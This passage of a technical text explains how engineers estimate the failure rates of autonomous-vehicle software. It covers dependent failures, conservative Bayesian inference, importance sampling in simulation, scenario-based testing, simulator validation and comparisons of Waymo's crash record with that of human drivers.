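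A moderate amount of testing can also make dependent versions look independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. That is hundreds of times more often than if they failed independently, but a 100-year test would probably not include a joint failure.

In the best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different people make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

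This second effect can be large. Suppose one dangerous situation in 1,000 is hard, perhaps because the person is lying in the road. A car has two detectors, each of which misses 10% of the hard situations and none of the others. Each detector therefore misses one situation in 10,000 overall, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of one in 100 million. The true rate is 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 100,000, even if the detectors fail independently of each other in hard situations. Detectors trained on the same images would probably do worse.

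A very simple backup is more promising. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers a complex main system that fails on one demand in 10,000 and a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults. If there is a 1% chance that the backup has a fault, and this is independent of whether the main system fails, both will fail together on at most one demand in a million. Littlewood finds this kind of independence more plausible than independence between the failures of two systems. The backup must be simple enough that people can believe it has no faults, which rules out a second learned detector.

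### A clean run as a forecast

The 95% in the 3/*r* rule describes the test, not the probability that the car is safe. That probability also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe beforehand. Bayesian statistics includes those beliefs by starting with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and updating it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini ask what a clean run shows if nothing else is known. One way to represent this ignorance is to treat every failure rate *r* as equally plausible at the start. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, low rates have become more plausible than high ones, and the probability density of *r* is *t*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*<sub>0</sub></sup>. Averaging over all the possible rates gives the probability of another *t* hours without a failure:

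$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\, t_0 e^{-rt_0}\, dr = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, this is one half. A car that has handled 300,000 dangerous situations without a miss therefore has an even chance of handling the next 300,000 without one. It has a 95% chance of getting through about the next 16,000 without a miss.

This is compatible with the 3/*r* rule. The same starting assumption gives a 95% probability that the miss rate is below one in 100,000. But the rate could easily be one in 300,000, and then another run of the same length would have about a 63% chance of containing a miss.

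A stronger prior would give a better forecast, but it needs some basis other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of engineers who want even odds that a system will last a million hours but will test it for only 1,000. The engineers essentially have to believe in those odds before the test begins.

A good record with the same development method could justify some of that belief. If *n* earlier projects all succeeded and nothing else is known, the estimated probability that the next will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. Even this estimate assumes the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

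### Prior evidence under worst-case assumptions

A prior can also be wrong. In a 2025 talk, Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, returned to this problem under the heading "A brief update on inevitable doubt". Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one-in-10-million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% turn out much worse, with a chance of one in 100. A passenger on a new model cannot tell which kind it is, so the risk could be as high as

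$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}$$

That is 10,000 times the certified figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the certification was wrong. The percentages are illustrative, but the effect explains why regulators value evidence that looks superfluous. If a second argument showed that even the bad models have accidents on at most one flight in 10,000, the bound would fall to about one in 100,000.

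Safe flights also lower the bound, because testing would soon expose a model that crashed once in 100 flights. But the most troublesome kind of bad model crashes too often to meet the safety target, yet rarely enough to have survived the flights so far.

Conservative Bayesian inference deals with exactly this case. The assessor does not have to supply a full prior, which few people could justify. They state only what the evidence supports, such as being 90% sure that the miss rate is at most *ε*, and the method then finds the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. Let *a* be this initial confidence and *b* the limit that the car has to meet, with *ε* smaller than *b*. After *n* situations without a miss, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most *b* is at least

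$$\frac{a(1-\varepsilon)^n}{a(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}$$

In this worst case, a good car has a miss rate of exactly *ε*, the highest the assessor's statement allows, so its chance of a clean run is as low as possible. A bad car has a rate just above *b*, which gives it the best chance of passing by luck.

Suppose the developers aimed for one miss in a million, and the assessor wants to be 95% sure that the car meets the limit of one in 100,000. The number of situations needed depends heavily on the initial confidence:

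| Initial confidence that the car meets one in a million | Situations without a miss needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 75% | 205,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is initially 90% sure saves nearly three quarters of the testing. One who starts with even odds needs slightly more than the 3/*r* rule requires, because the calculation uses the worst case for anything the assessor has not specified. One who starts at 95% needs no testing, because that confidence already meets the requirement. The method protects against unjustified details in the prior, but it provides no way to check whether the 90% was justified. For a learned detector, a high held-out score would not justify it, since Rule 8, under which the vehicle drives over fallen pedestrians, can have the same score as Rule 2, under which it brakes for them.

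### Records that leave out the type of failure

Even a method designed to be cautious can give over-optimistic results if the records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. A coarse record contains the number of failures but not their types.

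In their example, the assessor starts 90% sure that the monitor fails on at most about one decision in 9 billion. The monitor then makes about 900 billion correct decisions, which raises the assessor's worst-case confidence to the required 95% for a slightly higher limit on the failure rate. A single failure then lowers that confidence. Using the coarse record, the assessor would need roughly 10 billion further correct decisions to return to 95%. If the record also gave the type of failure, the assessor would need about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each making ten decisions a second around the clock, would make 10 billion decisions in a little over a day and 10 trillion in about three years.

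The difference comes from the least favourable prior. With a coarse record, the worst-case good monitor fails almost as often as the worst-case bad one, so a single failure barely distinguishes them. Once the assessor knows that the monitor missed a danger, they must consider a good monitor whose few failures are nearly all needless interventions. Such a monitor would almost never miss a danger, so the miss is strong evidence that the monitor is bad.

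Salako and Muhammad assume that each type of failure has a probability of at least one in a thousand trillion per decision. If the assessor cannot justify any such minimum for each type, no number of correct decisions restores the lost confidence. The exact gap therefore depends on extreme assumptions, and they call their reliability targets illustrative. Their practical remedy, when the record omits the failure types, is to repeat the calculation for every possible combination of types and use the lowest confidence. If there are no failures, the coarse and detailed records give the same answer.

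For the braking system, this means that a log of "errors" is not enough. It has to separate missed pedestrians from ghost braking.

### Assumptions that adaptation breaks

All of these calculations assume that the system stays the same, the mix of situations stays the same, one result does not affect another, and somebody knows the right answer for each trial. All four assumptions are less likely to hold for adaptive systems.

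Adding up test hours assumes that the system stays the same. If a controller changes its own settings, 1,000 hours of testing may be an hour each on 1,000 slightly different controllers. Butler and Finelli note that such a system needs even more testing than an unchanging one, because engineers would have to put it into a random state typical of each point in its mission and test it there. For example, the gains in Rohrs and colleagues' controller rose slowly while it flew well, so its early success was no guide to its later behaviour.

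A system's failure rate depends on the mix of situations it encounters. For example, Rule 8 could meet the target in most of a city but miss it near a nightclub district, where more people are lying in the road. The software's own behaviour can also change the mix, since a version that drives closer to parked cars will encounter more people stepping out from between them.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how an average hides differences between situations. They tested an object detector on about 24,700 people in a collection of driving images, and it found 65% of them. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 out of 22. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, but the overall result does not reveal a problem. Herd and colleagues therefore tally results separately for each combination of conditions such as weather and light, and weight them by how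 often each combination occurs. This shows which combinations have too little data, but it does not supply the missing data. With 60 combinations, supporting a separate claim of one miss in 100,000 for each would require testing in 18 million dangerous situations.

**Independent trials.** SMIRK's misses came in clusters, and whole situations can cluster too. If engineers make 300,000 tests by replaying 3,000 recorded streets 100 times each with small changes, they may have little more evidence than 3,000 tests would provide, which is enough to support a failure-rate limit of one in 1,000. If the system learns during testing, the trials also depend on one another because each situation changes the software that faces the next.

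Salako and Muhammad calculated what happens if an assessor is not quite certain that trials are independent. As the run of failure-free trials gets longer, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first, then falls and tends to zero. It falls because a very long run without failures can also mean that easy conditions tend to persist and hard ones have not yet occurred. The fall begins later if the assessor is more certain of independence.

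Testing requires a known right answer for each situation, so somebody has to notice each miss. If reviewers overlook half of the misses at random, a clean record of 300,000 situations supports a limit of only one miss in 50,000. If they overlook the same people the detector does, such as those who appear as dark shapes at the edge of the image, no number of situations is enough. When a car brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may or may not have been necessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually with a simulation that may be wrong.

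In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back after two decades and accept that computers now let engineers simulate far more operation than before. The main doubt is then about the test equipment and the means of deciding which results are correct, rather than the number of tests.

### What survives a software update

Software updates regularly break the first assumption. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety specialists, Koopman (2025) warns that every update to a driverless car could invalidate earlier experience, perhaps every week. Whether it does depends on what the engineers can show about the change.

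The most cautious approach, which Littlewood recommends, is to treat a safety-critical program as new after every fix and count only the failure-free operation since then. A fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and earlier operation provides no evidence about that fault. Under this rule, a braking system updated weekly would need to handle 300,000 dangerous situations without failure every week.

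A developer could instead argue from the trend, since each of the last few releases was better than the one before. This is the reliability growth model again, and it works reasonably well for modest targets. But it assumes that the latest change didn't make the system worse, and Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that in some large systems a fix eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good. There is less reason to expect the trend to continue when a network is retrained because, unlike fixing a bug, retraining can alter millions of parameters at once.

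The more useful argument is that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that brings such arguments into conservative Bayesian inference. As a simplified example, suppose the old version handled 3 million dangerous situations without a miss, which makes the engineers 95% sure that its miss rate was at most one in a million. Other evidence makes them 95% sure that the update did not increase the rate. Each step has at most a 5% chance of error, so they can be at least 90% sure that the new version's rate is also at most one in a million. According to the table of initial confidence, they then need 83,000 new situations without a miss to be 95% confident that the rate is at most one in 100,000. If they are only 80% sure that the update did not increase the rate, they need 205,000.

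The safety record from before an update can provide much of the evidence that the updated system is safe, provided that the claim of "no worse" has good support. If the update changed only the navigation display, and engineers can show that the display does not affect the brakes, the support is strong. If they retrained the pedestrian detector, they have to rule out new blind spots, and a higher average score does not rule them out.

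Developers can also limit the damage if a safety claim is wrong. In an approach that Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping, a company first releases the software to a few cars and claims only that they will be safe for a short period. Safe operation during that period supports a somewhat larger release, though the public still bears a risk at each stage.

### Systems with modest targets

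Many systems do not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk. They also insisted in 2011 that they had never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

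Nuclear protection systems are a good example because they have to act only when something else has gone wrong. To be 99% sure that such a system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, engineers need about 4,600 demands without a failure. For one in 10,000, they need about 46,000, and Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of that size on the software protecting the British reactor Sizewell B. Before this software entered service, the experts assessing it had judged that the evidence did not support the original target of one in 10,000. They accepted one in 1,000, and engineers who re-examined the safety of the whole plant found that this was enough. The reactor also has a much simpler, hard-wired backup.

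Emergency braking also has a backup, the driver. If drivers fail to react in one dangerous situation in 100, a braking system that misses one in 1,000 would reduce the combined rate to one in 100,000. Engineers could support that claim with 3,000 situations instead of 300,000. But this calculation again assumes that the two fail independently. A person in dark clothes on an unlit road is hard for both the driver and the camera to see, and drivers who trust the system may pay less attention. Engineers would therefore need to measure how often the system misses in situations where drivers fail, and those are harder to collect.

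The natural standard for a driverless car is how well people drive. Commercial driverless fleets have long since passed Kalra and Paddock's minimum distances of 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. Showing a 20% improvement takes about 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes, which a large fleet can also drive. For these outcomes, the reply to Butler and Finelli succeeds, because observation can show whether a given fleet does better than people, as long as its software and surroundings do not change too much during that time.

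Claims about deaths are harder to support, and a low injury rate is not enough to establish them. Human drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for every death, but software may have a different ratio. It could avoid nearly all minor collisions and still drive at full speed into a person lying in the road. The human standard is also imprecise. Koopman points out that crash rates vary greatly with the driver and the conditions, which lets companies choose a flattering comparison, such as comparing their own low-risk driving with an average that includes bad weather and dangerous roads.

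## Simulation and staged test scenarios

Even a large fleet gathers evidence about deaths slowly, because the situations that lead to them are rare. Developers therefore create such situations deliberately, with dummies on a test track or with simulated people. A simulator can run thousands of encounters at once, and it can show a child stepping out from behind a parked van without endangering a real child. But if dangerous situations are as rare in the simulation as on real streets, nearly all the computing time goes to uneventful driving.

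### Importance sampling

Suppose a collision has a probability *p* of one in a million per encounter. Engineers simulate *n* encounters at their natural frequencies and count the collisions. The typical error of their estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

An error of 10% requires *np* = 100, which means about 100 collisions and therefore 100 million runs.

Importance sampling needs far fewer. Engineers make dangerous situations more common in the simulator than on the road, and give each collision a weight that corrects for the change. If *P*(*x*) is the natural probability of situation *x*, *q*(*x*) its probability in the simulator, and *I*(*x*) is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

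$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

For example, suppose a car hits a pedestrian only when the person steps out at the last moment and low sun is dazzling the camera. Each condition occurs independently in one encounter in 1,000, so they coincide in one in a million. The engineers raise both frequencies to one in ten. A collision now happens in about one run in 100, which is 10,000 times too often, so they give each collision a weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 runs they see about 100 collisions, and the estimate is 100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. The error is about 10%, the same as with 100 million plain runs.

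The ideal simulator would produce only failures, in proportion to their natural probabilities. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that nobody can build it because the calculation requires the very failure probability being estimated. In practice, engineers have to find many failures first and then concentrate sampling around them.

### Failures missing from the sample

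Suppose the same car also drives into people lying in the road in three encounters in a million, which raises the true collision rate to four in a million. If every simulated pedestrian stands upright, the 10,000 runs still give an estimate of one in a million with an error of 10%. That error reflects only the variation among the simulated runs, so more runs would reduce it without correcting the estimate.

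The estimate is right on average only if *q*(*x*) is above zero for every situation that can cause a collision. Even then, a single estimate can be far from the true rate. Suppose the engineers include fallen pedestrians but leave this type of collision at its natural frequency. There is a 97% chance that none of the 10,000 runs will contain such a collision, and the estimate will then be a quarter of the true rate. In the other 3% of cases, a single collision with a weight of about 1 will push the estimate up to roughly one in 10,000, or 25 times the true rate. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but engineers normally produce only one.

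In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn that this kind of "dangerous under-estimation" can go undetected when nobody can inspect how the tested system works. Their remedy, first published in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), is to train a classifier to identify the region where failures occur, then use that region to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. A poor classifier makes this bound too high rather than too low. But the bound can cover only the variables in the simulator, so it would not help if the simulator left out posture.

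Long drives are harder still, because every other vehicle makes a new choice several times a second. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) say in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that existing importance sampling does not scale to such sequences. Their method adjusts the sampling to the simulation's current state and gave more accurate estimates of failure probability than the alternatives on four test systems.

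### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to control how often dangerous moves are sampled in the surrounding traffic. Most simulated vehicles drive as people do, but the network sets the probability that the most threatening one makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task because almost every moment of driving is harmless and provides no information about crashes. The network learned after Feng and colleagues removed the harmless moments from the training data, which made up 99.3% of the time steps in the simpler version.

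In a test with 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, plain simulation needed 190 million drives to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Simulation with the trained traffic needed about 91,000, a reduction by a factor of 2,100. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic, so the reduction was about a tenth of what it would have been if every crash had carried equal weight in the estimate. For a real car surrounded by virtual traffic, 156 tests on one track and 117 on another were enough, compared with more than 20 million without the method.

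One version of the training went wrong in the way described above. Its traffic caused more and more crashes as training continued, yet the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues could see the error because they had also run 234 million plain simulations. A developer who adopts the method to avoid those simulations will not have them for comparison. The method varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. Adding weather, for instance, would require data on how often each kind occurs.

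### The behavioural assessment of October 2026

The same research group at the University of Michigan has since built this kind of sampling into a test that an outside body could give to any driverless car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* gives the results. The assessment combines set scenarios, similar to a human driving test, with a long drive through simulated traffic.

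For the set scenarios, the team chose 14 skills relevant to city driving and described each scenario by a few numbers. When another vehicle cuts in, for example, the numbers are its distance and speed relative to the tested car. They took the natural range of these numbers from 11,701 recorded cut-ins, then graded each combination by how hard the tested car would have to brake. They left out "trivial" cases, which need little or no response, and "infeasible" ones, which would require harder braking than the recorded drivers had shown. From the rest, they drew riskier cases more often. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides in any attempt.

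The main system tested was Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that Liu and colleagues say may not match commercial systems. In simulation, it passed the tests for 6 of the 14 skills. The table shows some of the results.

| Situation | Cases | Cases with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% |
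| Oncoming vehicle straying into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Vehicle turning left across the car's path | 99 | 56% |
| Tested car turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

The difference between the two pedestrian results is similar to the problem in the Tempe crash, where Uber's designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Autoware would have received a perfect score for pedestrians if the test had included only crosswalks.

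The simulated drive consisted of about 3,500 laps of a small town with roundabouts and traffic lights. After weighting, Autoware's estimated crash rate was one per 332 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The laps also exposed faults that nobody had been looking for. In one roundabout, a vehicle edging in at a particular angle made the software plan a new path and then stop permanently. The team reported this to the developers, who fixed it.

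In both simulated tests, the software received the true positions of all surrounding objects instead of having to detect them. The results therefore concern only its decisions, and would have been the same even if its detector missed every fallen pedestrian. To choose dangerous moves, the simulator used a model of a human driver in place of the tested car, so it concentrates on situations that are hard for people. A situation that is easy for people but confuses the software may be almost as rare in the simulator as it is on the road.

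On a test track, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 faced a robot-driven dummy car turning across its path and a dummy child crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It passed all ten cases. Liu and colleagues present this as a demonstration that the method works on real cars, and ten passes cannot show much more. Even if the cases had been sampled at random, ten passes would support only the claim that the car fails in less than about 26% of such cases.

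### When to stop testing

Passing tests of all 14 skills, or even of 1,400, would not give a probability of failure. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that scenario testing has no sound rule for when to stop and no way to say how much risk remains afterwards. Developers often measure coverage, the share of listed scenarios or combinations they have tried. But coverage depends on how finely they divide the list, and even full coverage does not measure how often the car will fail on the road. To estimate that, developers also need to know how often each type of scenario occurs in real driving.

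Scenario tests may still be a better way to find faults, but Zhao and colleagues show that this depends on where the faults are. Suppose engineers can run 10,000 tests and divide them equally among 100 types of scenario. A single fault affects only one type, where it causes a failure in 1% of cases. The 100 tests of that type have a 63% chance of finding the fault, however common the type is on the road.

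If they instead draw the 10,000 tests at random from normal driving, their chance of finding the fault depends on how common the affected type of situation is. They have only about a 1% chance if it makes up one situation in 10,000, but are almost certain to find the fault if it makes up one in five. Scenario testing is therefore much better at finding the rare fault, which would cause one failure in a million situations, but it has a 37% chance of missing the common one, which would cause one in 500. The number of faults found is thus a poor measure of how much safety has improved. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use.

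Other researchers have tried to directly reduce the amount of road testing. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, start from an example in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise even when no part of a car has malfunctioned. In the example, an emergency-braking system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The 3/*r* rule then gives the distance the car must drive without braking needlessly.

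Testers can shorten that distance by taking into account that needless braking often hurts nobody. Suppose, with invented figures, that the limit is one rear-end collision per million kilometres, which requires 3 million kilometres of testing. If another car is close behind in one case in 20, and half of those cars fail to stop, only one needless braking in 40 causes a collision. The system may then brake needlessly up to 40 times per million kilometres, and 75,000 kilometres of testing are enough. But these fractions can depend on the system. A system that brakes needlessly mainly in heavy traffic will have a car close behind it in more than one case in 20.

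Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including scenario tests and simulated driving. They found that all ten had gaps or other substantial weaknesses, and that none could replace road testing completely. They rated simulated driving as not yet ready for this use, though they stress that the ratings are their own judgement.

### Checking a simulator against the world

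An obvious way to check a simulator is to run the same tests in it and in reality. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a small model car on indoor courses with obstacles. They compared two kinds of driving software: a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, and a system that located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path around them. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

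| Course and software | Real car | Simulator | Real car with simulated sensor data | Real car with virtual objects added to real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard course, camera network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard course, depth sensor | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |

The simulator was too pessimistic in one case and too optimistic in the other two, so no single safety factor could correct it. On an easier course, every run succeeded in all four set-ups, so a comparison on that course alone would have made the simulator look accurate.

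Given the same commands, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one and turned left more tightly, but the main problem was perception. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the depth-sensor software the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs on the hard course. The Michigan team bypassed perception. Adding virtual objects to real sensor data gave the closest match, although such tests need a physical car and run no faster than real time. The runs are few and the car is tiny, so the exact figures may not carry over to full-sized vehicles.

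Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical version of the check and illustrate it with invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but the data give only 83%. More simulation raises this only to 91%. After they improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 situations (2.9%) and narrowly meets the 95% target.

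A tolerance of two percentage points may be adequate for near misses, but it is 2,000 times the target of one missed pedestrian in 100,000 dangerous situations. If the car met that target, 500 real situations would almost certainly contain no misses, so a simulator in which the car never missed anyone would match them perfectly. To check the simulator precisely enough for that target by comparing failure counts, engineers would need hundreds of thousands of real situations, which they could use to test the car itself. Zhao and colleagues therefore say that trust in a simulator must also depend on the quality of its physical models and how well it was developed. They add that two similar failure rates can consist of very different failures.

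The Michigan team's simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the real records. The team had adjusted the drivers' errors to reproduce real crash statistics, so the close match shows that the adjustment worked. It is weaker evidence about how those drivers would react to an unfamiliar kind of car.

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies on the gap between simulation and reality. They found that 76% tried to reduce the gap, mostly by making scenarios, other road users or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both sensor accuracy and collisions. More realistic images help, but they do not establish that a car will pass and fail the same tests in simulation and in the real world.

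### Scenario lists as specifications

A list of scenarios, each with a pass criterion, is a specification. In the earlier notation, each scenario is a situation *x*, and its criterion defines the permitted responses *S*(*x*). Any response is permitted in situations not on the list, so Rule 8 would pass if the list contained only the five labelled situations in the braking example.

The Michigan scenarios have gaps of this kind. They represent types of crash that made up 63.3% of those reported in the surrounding county in 2021, all by human drivers. The scenario for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk varies the person's distance and speed but not their posture, so adding more cases would never include someone lying down. The team calculates a confidence level for each skill using the smoothness assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, but this covers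 only differences in the numbers the team chose to vary.

The pass criterion also has gaps, because only a collision counts as a failure. When another vehicle cut in, Autoware braked too cautiously in about four out of five cases and still passed. Liu and colleagues record such behaviour separately and note that it can cause rear-end crashes. Their set scenarios leave out trivial cases such as an empty road, where ghost braking would be most obvious.

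Testers also have to decide which collisions to blame on the car, since some are unavoidable. Under a United Nations regulation on automated driving, the car is at fault if a "careful and competent" human driver would have avoided the crash. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, applied three mathematical models of safe driving to the same set of simulated collisions. The car was at fault in 88.7%, 79.7% and 97.1% of them under the three models respectively. It was at fault under all three in 73.8% of collisions and under none in 2.2%, so in the remaining 24% the verdict depended on the choice of model. The phrase "careful and competent" does not specify which model to use.

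Free-running simulation depends less on a list of scenarios. It revealed the fault in the roundabout, for which no one had written a scenario, because many vehicles were interacting over a long drive. But it can only combine elements that somebody put into the simulator. A published list has the advantage that outsiders can read it, notice that it has no case of a person lying in the road, and ask for one. Engineers can then add the case quickly, although they often learn what to add only after a real fleet has encountered the situation unprepared.

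## What driverless fleets show on public roads

Engineers who test with chosen scenarios have to estimate how often each one occurs on the road. That estimate is unnecessary for a fleet in service, because its cars encounter situations as often as they arise on their routes, including ones nobody thought to simulate. Waymo's driverless taxis have the most informative record because the company publishes how far they drive with nobody at the wheel. Other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage, so outsiders can count their crashes but cannot calculate a crash rate.

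### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

In July 2026 IIHS, the American road-safety institute, released an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

The main difficulty is that companies and human drivers report different things. Federal rules at the time required companies to report almost any contact, including one case in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police.

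Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates from 1,692 federal records covering all the companies, leaving 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these, mostly because the incident happened off public roads, was not really a crash, or involved a car that a person was driving. They read the written account of each of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

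Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over 49.96 million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles over about 222 billion miles, based on police records and official mileage estimates. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75% lower.

The result depends heavily on the judgement about what a reasonable person would report. The rate for Waymo's driverless cars would be 83% above the human rate if all 372 of their incidents in the final sample counted, but 88% below it if only the 25 clear "yes" cases did.

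However, the difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308 Waymo incidents they judged too minor. A rough check suggests they did not. Across all companies, the police had some involvement in 16% of the dismissed incidents. If the same share of Waymo's 308 should have counted, the total would rise from 64 to about 113, still 44% below the human rate.

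### Uncertainty in four cities

The averages for individual cities are much less certain. The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over Waymo's mileage at each area's human crash rate. The ranges come from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and assume that crashes are independent and the human rates are exact.

| Area | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's rate compared with people's | 95% range |
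|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 555,000 | 2 | 1.9 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

The Austin data are compatible with Waymo's cars crashing anywhere from an eighth as often as people to almost four times as often. One crash fewer would have made Waymo's rate there 48% lower than the human rate, and one more would have made it 55% higher. Teoh and colleagues report a rate 3% higher than the human rate, while IIHS's summary of the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 4%. The difference seems to be rounding, since the rounded rates give 3% and the original counts give 4%.

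The expected crashes in the four areas add up to 192. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer. The mix of cities therefore hardly affects the overall result.

Other differences are harder to rule out. About 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo seems to have driven on slower roads, but nobody has published mileage by speed limit, so the effect on the comparison is unknown. The human crash rates are also inexact. Official mileage for the San Francisco area jumped by 28% in 2024, possibly because of a data error. If mileage had stayed at the 2023 level, Waymo's crash rate there in 2024 would have been 46% below the human rate instead of 31%.

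The study includes even fewer crashes relevant to the braking example. Waymo had one in which its car and a pedestrian came into contact, where human drivers would have had about four. The confidence interval runs from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it. The study is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes overall, but it cannot establish that they hit fewer pedestrians.

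### Waymo's own figures

Waymo released newer figures in September 2026, based on 271 million driverless miles up to the end of June. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, the company reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, 93% fewer crashes with pedestrians, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The figures cover Atlanta and the four cities in the Institute's study.

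Waymo's researchers have used two methods in earlier studies to account for unreported crashes by human drivers. One adds an estimate of the missing crashes to the police records. The other counts only crashes that people almost always report, such as those that set off an airbag.

Crash rates depend heavily on the details of the comparison. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 3.8 per million miles, and Waymo's cars had about 185. The Institute's human rate was only 1.5 per million miles. Correcting it for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report raises it to 2.2, so other differences must explain the rest of the gap, perhaps in which roads or injuries each comparison includes.

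The Institute nevertheless found nearly the same reduction, with 81% fewer injury crashes. The general finding is more credible because two different methods support it. But both comparisons depend on mileage and crash reports supplied by Waymo, and part of the reduction arises because nearly half of Waymo's cars in the Institute's 64 crashes had nobody inside who could be hurt.

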